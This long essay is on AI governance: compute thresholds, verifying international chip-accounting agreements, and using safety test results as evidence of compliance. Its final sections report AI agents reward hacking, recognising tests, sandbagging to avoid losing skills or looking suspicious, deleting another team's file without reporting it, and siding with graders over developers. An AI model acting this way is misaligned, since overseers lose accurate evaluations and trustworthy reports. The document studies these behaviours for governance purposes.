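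Regulators could lower the threshold on a schedule if they knew how fast training was becoming more efficient. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure this by training small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Over three years, a regulator using that rate would divide the threshold by about 7, while one using Amodei's would divide it by 64. Patel and Han's rate may not apply to the leading models, though, because their tests used at most a millionth of the compute set by the EU's threshold, and they think better model design mattered mainly because it made much larger runs possible.

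Progress may also come in bursts. One way to track it is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss for models going back to 2022, all measured on the same sample of its own code. At METR, Cotra and Denain calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

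The newer models may also have used more compute, so this jump doesn't measure efficiency alone. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of research and a stock of unused computing capacity at once. If so, the pace could soon drop back. But if efficiency gains arrive in bursts, a threshold that falls by a fixed percentage each year will often be too high or too low.

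### Limiting what training achieves

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the data in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) because he wants developers to compare pretraining loss and base shared safety standards on it. Each developer would promise not to pass a common loss limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The limit wouldn't loosen as training became more efficient, because loss reflects what training achieved, regardless of how much compute it used.

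In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's loss curve. He supports shared measures but warns that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, a gap due largely to reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

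Comparing companies by perplexity would also be difficult because, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the score depends on the data and on how a developer divides text into tokens. Compute doesn't have this problem. Before a developer could pass a limit, someone would still have to judge whether its monitoring was good enough.

### Compute that the training total misses

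A legal total that includes reinforcement learning still leaves out the compute used to run a model after training. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering and does better on many tasks when it has more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the much smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, had set its threshold at 10^26. Reasoning models have since driven a faster rise in three of the four capability measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026).

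Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third as many as training on one. Once Llama 3.1 has generated about 47 trillion tokens, three times as many as Meta trained it on, running it has taken as much compute as training it did. None of the compute used to run it counts towards the thresholds. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a model trained with only 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26 if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts.

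Developers can also train a model on another model's outputs, a method called distillation. Suppose a company has Llama 3.1 write a trillion tokens and uses them to train a small model with 8 billion parameters:

| What the company counts | Total for the small model |
|---|---|
| Training the small model | 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Also generating the trillion tokens | 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Also training Llama 3.1 | 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP |

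The largest total for the same small model is about 800 times the smallest. The smallest is misleadingly low because the small model benefits from what went into the large one, while the largest is misleadingly high because the small model won't have all of the large one's abilities. Under EU guidelines, the original model's compute counts when classifying a distilled model, according to Technology's Legal Edge. But a company that pays for access to a rival's model may not know how much compute the rival used.

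### The case for compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and compares it with two alternatives. A risk threshold, such as a maximum yearly chance of a catastrophe, is closest to what matters but the hardest to estimate. A capability threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, is easier to test but doesn't show how likely harm is. Compute is a proxy for capability, so it is a step further from risk, but it is the easiest of the three to measure.

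They would therefore use compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The Institute for Law & AI takes the same view in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* and adds that regulators need a way to update the threshold. Compute suits this job because developers can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), outsiders can also verify it, though it will become less useful if the link between compute and capability weakens.

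This is a good defence of the current laws. If the threshold covers a harmless model, its developer does some unnecessary testing. Missing a dangerous model is worse, and it becomes more likely as training grows more efficient, unless someone lowers the threshold. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, the state's Department of Technology may advise legislators on changing who is covered, so an update depends on legislators acting in time.

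Climate policy also uses filters, such as the 25,000-tonne threshold in the American reporting programme, but there the filter and the report use the same unit. An AI developer that crosses a compute threshold has to produce evaluations and written plans instead, and how much those prove is a separate question. The defence of compute as a filter also doesn't apply to Christoph's permits or to a treaty that caps training runs, because both monitor compute itself.

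### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies. Their illustrative wording would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI. Large companies change more slowly than models, so legislators wouldn't have to revise the threshold as often. The rules could also cover dangers that don't come from any one model, such as a spy stealing a training method or an employee sabotaging a company's security.

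They also have a good argument against using dangerous capabilities as the trigger for regulation. A law that applied only once a developer found that its model could do something dangerous would give the developer a reason not to look. A spending threshold avoids this because looking for danger doesn't affect whether the law applies.

A threshold of $1 billion a year in research spending would miss a small company that used efficient methods to build a dangerous model for less, and the falling cost of compute makes this easier. Companies can also argue about which spending counts as research, much as governments did over clean energy. California already combines a company test with a model test, but most duties apply only to developers that meet both, so a developer can avoid them by failing either one. A law that applied to developers that met either test would leave fewer gaps but would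 also cover more companies that pose little risk.

### Scale and care

Compute does well as a unit when judged by the five questions, since anyone can count operations once the rules settle which ones to include. It is harder for outsiders to check. A large data centre is hard to hide, and its power supply limits how many operations it can perform, but the same chips can train a new model or answer users' questions, so size and power supply alone don't show how much compute went into training. Regulators can ask a domestic cloud company for its records, but checking chips in a rival country is much harder.

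Assigning compute to a party is mainly a matter of law. The EU holds the provider responsible wherever its chips are. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, although someone could remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that.

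Adding up compute across developers can give a correct total of operations, but that total is a poor measure of danger because it doesn't show how large the biggest training run was or how efficiently anyone trained. A developer would struggle to hide a huge run from the company that rents it the chips. It could more easily make a capable model's training compute look small by using distillation or a favorable counting rule.

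Even a perfect count would measure only the size of a training run. Suppose two developers each use 9 × 10^25 FLOP under a cap of 10^26. One tests its model for six months and guards the weights closely, while the other posts the weights online the day training ends. Both have complied. The cap may still reduce the danger from both by limiting the size of their training runs, but it doesn't reward either developer for being careful.

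## Accounting for AI chips between rival states

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, neither could order the other's cloud companies to hand over their records, and either government might itself be hiding a training run. Each would therefore need evidence that didn't depend on the other's honesty.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get that evidence, called compute accounting. Each party declares its AI chips and what it used them for. Inspectors then check that the declarations are true and account for all large-scale use, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. The researchers prefer to count chips because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little space to find.

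### Four claims to check

Inspectors have to check four claims:

| Claim | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| Each declared use happened as declared | A developer reports training one model but trained another |
| Each declared use follows the rules | A developer openly reports a model that skipped a required safety test |
| Known data centres did nothing else on a large scale | A data centre fits in an extra training run and doesn't report it |
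| No large group of chips is undeclared | A state operates a secret data centre |

If all four claims are true, the party can't have broken the rules on a large scale. But a state that wants to cheat will look for the claim that inspectors check least well. Suppose inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a false declaration, a 90% chance of catching unreported work in a known data centre and a 30% chance of finding a secret one. The state will build a secret data centre, so the chance of catching it is 30%, and getting better at catching false declarations, from 95% to 99%, wouldn't raise it. In the earlier example of five parties that can't observe one another's effort, a 30% chance of noticing a slip was too low to deter cheating.

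To check the first claim, inspectors can repeat some of the training. The developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals. The inspectors choose some intervals at random, start from the saved weights and train with the declared data and code. The result should roughly match the next saved copy. If 5% of the intervals were false and a false one always failed this test, repeating 60 of them would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one. In practice, a developer may be able to fake results that pass, and better tests are still a research problem.

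This method requires access to the weights, data and code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the work on a small, jointly guarded group of computers. People the inspectors trust would run the computers, and people the developer trusts would control what leaves the building. The inspectors would receive little more than a pass or fail result.

### Adding up the operations

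To check the third claim, that known data centres did nothing else, inspectors can calculate the operations from the hardware, as a developer can for its own training run. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, meaning 40% of their top speed:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

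Inspectors can count the chips and the days. Utilisation is harder to determine, because it ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the task, the hardware and the software. If utilisation were 45% rather than 40%, the total would rise by an eighth, to 3.5 × 10^25.

An error of one eighth would be respectable in an emissions inventory, where the global uncertainty is about 8% for fossil carbon dioxide and about 30% for methane. But an eighth of this total is 3.9 × 10^24 operations, more than the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Slightly underreported emissions do only slightly more damage than reported, whereas a developer might use the hidden eighth of its computing to train the one model that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

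Baker and colleagues describe three ways to narrow the error with sensors. One is for inspectors to count the hours during which chips were active and assume that the developer used them efficiently. In the example, the chips were active for 21.6 million chip-hours, but a declared training run of 2.5 × 10^25 operations should have taken only 17.4 million at 40% utilisation, which leaves 4.2 million unexplained. The developer may have trained something else, or its engineers may have managed only 32% utilisation. Inspectors who assume high efficiency will suspect honest developers who fall short of it, but a lower assumption would let cheats hide extra training. Inspectors could reduce the problem by helping developers reach the expected efficiency.

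Inspectors could also estimate operations from the power that chips draw, but power draw also depends on the temperature, the kind of arithmetic and the wear on the chips, among other things. Developers may also repeat some calculations because storing the results would be slower, so the chips may do more operations than the model needs. The remaining option is to compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern that the declared work produces on trusted machines.

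All three methods will sometimes give ambiguous results. The proposed response is to request clarification first, then carry out a focused investigation, and demand a temporary shutdown or impose a partial penalty only if doubts remain. This should reduce the chance that a false alarm ends the agreement, as one did in the five-party example.

### Six layers, three of them nearly ready

A verification layer, in this plan, is a set of similar methods that together address all four claims. There are six:

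| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips produce signed records of what they run | Early versions exist, but secure ones need research and perhaps new chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data that passes between chips | Needs research, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters record power use and other physical signs, and inspectors repeat some of the work | Needs research, equipment and trusted computers |
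| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Ready, with unclear effectiveness |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Ready, with unclear effectiveness |
| National intelligence | States use informants, intercepted messages and other secret sources | In use, but hard for other countries to check |

Several layers can make up for one another's weaknesses. If three independent layers each had a 30% chance of finding a secret data centre, the chance that at least one found it would be 66%. The layers that rely on people aren't fully independent, though, because a project that keeps its secrets well will be harder for all of them to uncover.

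Records from the chips themselves would reveal the most about what they computed. But China would have to trust security features designed by an American company, or the United States would have to trust Chinese ones, and hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate taps and sensors avoid some of these problems because both sides can inspect them before anyone attaches them to existing chips.

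Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists 529 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, and any of them might report a violation. Inspectors could require all relevant employees to visit the inspectors' office regularly, for the same length of time, so that an employer can't tell who reported something. Whistleblowing will become less effective as AI systems take over more of the work and fewer people know what a company is doing.

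More recent work mostly confirms that the technical layers aren't ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring and controlling chips. States can already use cloud companies' records, power monitoring and physical inspection. The mechanisms that a treaty needs most, such as tamper-resistant meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, still require research. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such chips, and that the chips would take four more years to become widespread. Even if the companies started now, the chips wouldn't be widespread until 2032 at the earliest.

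*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a network tap that records a cluster's data traffic so that both sides can check it later. The design is schematic and doesn't address hidden clusters. One method, which uses security features already in chips, has had a practical trial. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined used it to run confidential safety tests. All three wanted the trial to succeed, so it is weak evidence that the method would hold up against a hostile state.

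### Finding the chips

The fourth claim, that nobody has a secret data centre, is easier to check for chips made after an agreement starts than for those already in use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore track each new chip from production to a declared data centre.

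About 20 million AI chips already exist. Epoch AI has used public sources to trace 78% of them to the companies that own them, but only 15% to specific data centres. It looked only for large sites, so a government could find many more. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for, a hundred times as many as in the example.

Large data centres are hard to hide because their chips use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. If one draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, analysts can reliably recognise it in satellite images because its cooling equipment is unusual for a building of its size. In a single study, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one, though intelligence agencies may do better. But smaller sites look much like other commercial buildings, and Koopmanschap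 and Barten conclude that a state determined to hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might succeed. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images only as a supplement to their six layers.

Electricity records have a similar limitation, because smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily day and night, as data centres do. Even at a known data centre, Ansari notes, power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from climate simulations or financial modelling, and nobody has published an estimate of how many false alarms relying on it would cause. Software that also uses data on network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but researchers haven't systematically tested it on users who try to mislead it.

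Some significant training runs use little power. Training the language model BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations and used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. That is less than a sixtieth of the power draw that makes a data centre easy to recognise from space.

AI differs most from HFC-23 in what can be measured from outside. When a chemical plant vents HFC-23, the wind carries the gas that the treaty restricts to instruments in another country. A data centre releases the same heat whether its chips trained a banned model or forecast the weather, and computation leaves nothing in the air for scientists to measure years later. Outsiders can see the building and estimate its computing capacity, but they usually need the owner's cooperation to learn what it computed.

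### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, believes that AI far more capable than humans would probably kill everyone if companies built it with today's methods. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would use chip accounting to prevent this, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each would have a veto over its decisions. The main limits are:

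| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training with more than 10^22 FLOP, below those limits | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Keeping a cluster with the computing power of more than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

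The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Many existing models exceed it, but people could go on using them. MIRI's researchers would rather limit what a model can do, but they propose limiting compute instead, for the same reason as lawmakers. For a monitored run, the developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data and use only methods from an approved list.

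Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% utilisation, they would take 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24. An owner who stays just under the cluster limit therefore can't realistically complete a banned run. The 10,000 chips in the example would perform 10^24 operations in three days. If the estimate of their utilisation over 90 days were off by five percentage points, their owner could hide nearly four banned runs.

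Sensors alone would therefore be too imprecise to enforce this treaty. The treaty would initially give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify. MIRI's *Summary* of its earlier research on verification suggests that on-site inspections could begin almost immediately, since they need no new technology.

Finding the chips would be harder. The treaty would give countries 120 days to move all clusters above the limit into declared facilities. But a cluster just above the limit is about 1/600 the size of the smallest cluster that analysts can reliably recognise from space. Governments would have to look for clusters too small to recognise this way with sales records, electricity data, informants and surprise inspections, and they would probably miss some.

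### Research that needs few chips

Smaller clusters also come to matter as training becomes more efficient. MIRI's researchers assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. To keep the same level of control, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Home computers would eventually become powerful enough to matter, and MIRI thinks it would be morally undesirable to monitor them.

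The draft would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable and research that would undermine verification. Chip accounting is poorly suited to enforcing this ban. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. The treaty would leave clusters of up to twice that size unmonitored.

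Scher, who co-wrote the treaty, lists 28 ways to enforce a research ban. Governments could soon start using whistleblowers, interviews and conventional intelligence. Automated monitoring of what chips are doing needs more development. Inspectors could also check large declared training runs for methods that aren't on the approved list, since a new method would suggest banned research. An unexplained improvement in a model's abilities would be another reason to investigate.

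Some things would help governments enforce a research ban. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models, few enough for governments to track. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips, and larger numbers of chips are easier to notice. Most people would also obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would cut this research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

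However, AI systems may soon do most AI research. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any human experts, so inspectors would have fewer people to interview. For this reason, Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail as the compute needed for dangerous AI falls.

Scher acknowledges that a government that reviews researchers' code and papers and monitors their work devices could also use those powers against political opponents or harmless research. MIRI responds that an uncontrolled race could give a few people far more power than any inspectorate would have. How persuasive this is depends on how likely one thinks superintelligence is in the near future. MIRI also concedes that governments currently lack the political will for such a treaty.

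### More moderate agreements

States could agree on much less. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from a research group at the University of Oxford, rates several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them now and after five years of serious work:

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable now? | After five years of work? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
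| Share AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Sharing is politically limited because a country that gives away chips or knowledge can't be sure the recipient won't use them against it. Pooling resources is easier because a joint institution normally gives its members enough information to see what it does with their money and equipment.

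These ratings differ largely because of what each agreement requires a party to prove. A country can show that it contributed chips to a joint laboratory by pointing to those chips, but to show that it did no forbidden training anywhere, it also has to account for all its other chips. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can skip some of their four checks if a party only needs to prove that it did something.

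The "yes" for regulating data centres is more optimistic than the other studies' conclusions. The Oxford researchers made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. They think verification could still work if states install special devices in data centres and build a data centre that both sides trust for confidential checks. This is plausible for data centres that inspectors know about. Devices can't monitor a data centre that nobody has found, so the rating for a strict global limit also depends on how many chips are unaccounted for when the agreement starts.

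### Restraint and effort

Computing operations provide a common unit, as they do for legal thresholds, but without a state's help, outsiders can check its count only roughly. They can estimate the capacity of a large building but can't tell how its owner used it. A state would find it difficult to pretend that a known data centre was idle with inspectors inside. Hiding a few dozen chips would be much easier, so a strict limit is easier to evade than a loose one.

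It may also be unclear whom to blame for a violation. If a customer trains a banned model on rented chips, the cloud company and the government of the country where the chips are located may not have known. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring both to report violations they could reasonably be expected to notice. Inspectors could then treat a failure to report as a sign of complicity.

Chip accounting works best for verifying promises of restraint. Inspectors could confirm that a developer had delayed a worrying model, by stopping its training or not releasing it widely, at least in the data centres they know about. They could learn much less about other forms of safety effort. A company might comply with MIRI's limits by leaving its chips idle while doing no safety research and protecting its existing models badly.

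A developer could declare that it had spent a million chip-hours on safety tests, and inspectors could confirm it. But a thorough investigation and an easy test repeated thousands of times could both use that many chip-hours. Much useful safety work, such as guarding a building or thinking of a danger that nobody has tested for, also needs few chips.

Rules about the models themselves don't fully solve this. Baker and colleagues warn that even if inspectors can prove that a developer used fewer operations than the limit, or that its model scored below a set level on a test of dangerous abilities, someone still has to show that the rule reduces the danger. A model might stay within both limits and still help someone cause a disaster in a way the test didn't cover.

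## Safety test results as evidence of compliance

An agreement could limit how a model behaves in tests instead of how much computing went into it. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests that could provide a measure for such a limit. Among other things, it records how often AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks with little supervision) cheat on ordinary work. The rates for 20 models range from 0.8% to 62.8% of runs.

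### How often agents cheat

Cheating here, which researchers call reward hacking, means passing the check on a task without doing what the task was for. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) counts tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected as cheating. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of software files, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

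Gray Swan tests each model in 25 scenarios, repeats each variant five times and averages the share of runs with cheating across the scenarios. Some of the results are:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
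| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Testers can decide in several ways whether a run counts as cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three on programming tasks: extra tests that the agent can't see, an alarm for changes to the test files, and a second AI model that judges the agent's work. The AI judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also has an AI model read the records of runs, but treats the resulting counts as minimums because the model may miss some cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, though agents may also find loopholes that nobody planted.

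### A limit of 5%

Suppose governments agree that no model may cheat in more than 5% of runs, and check this with 125 independent runs. A model with a true cheating rate of 4% would fail by chance in about 23% of such checks, while one with a true rate of 8% would pass in about 12%. In the earlier example with five parties, a false-alarm rate of 10% was enough to eliminate nearly half of the gain from cooperating.

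Actual scores are also imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be above or below the limit. With 1,250 independent runs, the agent in the example that cheats 4% of the time would fail only about 4% of checks, and the worse agent would almost never pass. But rerunning the same 25 scenarios provides less information than testing new ones.

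An average also doesn't show which scenarios an agent cheats in. In a test with 25 scenarios, an agent that always cheats in one and never in the others has the same 4% average cheating rate as an agent that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. If the one scenario involves switching off a safety monitor, the first agent may be far more dangerous.

The result also depends on the instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate was 33.0% when the instructions didn't forbid cheating and 8.5% when they listed the forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure. A 10% limit would therefore mean little unless the agreement also fixed the wording of the instructions. The choice of test matters too. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried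 to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of a test called MirrorCode.

Finally, the agreement would have to name the models it covers. Results for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the company could comply with its newest model while customers kept using a much worse one.

### Validity and reliability

A measurement model is a rule for estimating something that can't be observed from things that can. Social scientists might use one to estimate a person's risk of reoffending from their criminal record. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that AI companies' safety policies are measurement models too. Anthropic's first policy used test results and other signs to place each AI model on a scale of safety levels, which stood for the unobservable risk of a catastrophe.

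Such a scale needs to be valid, meaning it measures what people want to know, and reliable, meaning different evaluators get the same answer. The faulty bathroom scale in the earlier example is reliable, but its readings are wrong.

Later work found problems with both. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested how often models refuse questions about biology, a common measure of safety. Kimi K2.6 refused most often but barely distinguished dangerous requests from legitimate ones. Grok 4.20 distinguished them better than Claude Opus 4.7 while refusing about half as often. A limit based on the refusal rate would therefore have favored the wrong model. As for reliability, *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites the UK institute's finding that scores for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the prompt was phrased as a question.

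Kasirzadeh also warned that several models could be dangerous together even if each passed its own test. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides some evidence for a milder version of this, from 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any work by teammates. Among those that saw a teammate's successful cheat, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of agents that had seen such a cheat earlier cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. The cheating rate measured on agents working alone may therefore be far lower than the rate at a company that uses them in teams.

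### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a model completes 3,000 test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is:

(1 − p)^3000

A model that fails on 0.1% of tasks would have about a 5% chance of producing the clean test record, so at 95% confidence the record rules out only failure rates above about 0.1%. A model with that failure rate would still fail about 1,000 times in a million tasks, and popular models handle far more tasks than that.

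Halving the failure rate a tester wants to rule out doubles the number of test runs needed. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes about three million clean runs. This might be practical for short questions but not for tasks that take an agent a day. The calculation also holds only if the test runs resemble real use, which is least likely for the unusual situations that cause rare failures.

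Attackers make rare failures more common by looking for them. In a Gray Swan competition in November 2026, 0.3% of attacks on GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, succeeded. If attacks were independent, an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attacks. Kasirzadeh writes that such tests depend on the testers' skill and imagination, which real attackers may exceed.

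### Models that recognise a test

Models can often tell a test from real use, although testers assume that a model behaves the same way in both. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed which web-research test it was taking. According to MIRI, the model then sometimes found the answers online and decoded them.

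Testers usually check whether a model has recognised a test by searching for remarks such as "this may be a test". Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that this may miss many cases. They compared the internal activity of six models when a prompt mentioned a real user and when it mentioned an AI evaluator. In every model, the same difference in activity separated real conversations from standard test questions better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's 3,000 answers to questions from an honesty test gave no sign that it had recognised a test. The difference in activity also barely predicted which answers would give such a sign. However, it may partly reflect the style of exam questions rather than anything like awareness.

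A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and experiments have given mixed results on whether it does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Bronson Schoen and colleagues, who added or removed reasoning about tests in models' written thoughts and found that this changed how often the models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues found that similar changes had small effects at most in other models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal awareness of being tested, the model sometimes became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. The size of the effect probably depends on the model and the temptation.

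Good test results are hard to interpret when a model may have recognised the tests, even if the effect on its behaviour is uncertain. OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from about 13% to 0.4%. But the training also made models better at recognising their situation, so *The Evaluation Differential* raises the possibility that part of the improvement came from recognising the tests. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model because its outputs too often mentioned that it was being tested.

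If an agreement limits dangerous abilities, a low score counts as compliance, so a model or its developer may have a reason to underperform. Apollo Research showed a model doing this in December 2024 with multiplication problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet normally got 99% right, but got 34% after reading that developers would remove its arithmetic skills if it scored above 50%.

Deliberate underperformance on safety tests is hard to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Training a model on a single correct example restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that had hidden nothing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, describes a real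 case. Anthropic found that a Claude Mythos model had obtained the correct answers without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### Siding with the grader

Developers often train models with an automatic grader, a program that scores each answer. A model that does what its developers want behaves just like one that does whatever the grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards the right things. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell the two kinds of model apart.

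The researchers made two copies of a model and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. The documents for one copy claimed that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The documents for the other copy claimed the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task. If the model followed its developers' wishes, it should break the promise less often when its documents said the leaders wanted honesty.

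The researchers did this with models saved early and late in one training run of o3, before any safety training:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. Other tests covered harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 sets of tasks, later models sided more with the grader against users and developers, but their behavior in conflicts between users and developers changed little. The increase was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed in the other two.

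To check the method, the researchers applied it to three models they had trained to please a known party. It mostly identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The o3 results also come from versions that OpenAI never released, so they don't show how its products behave.

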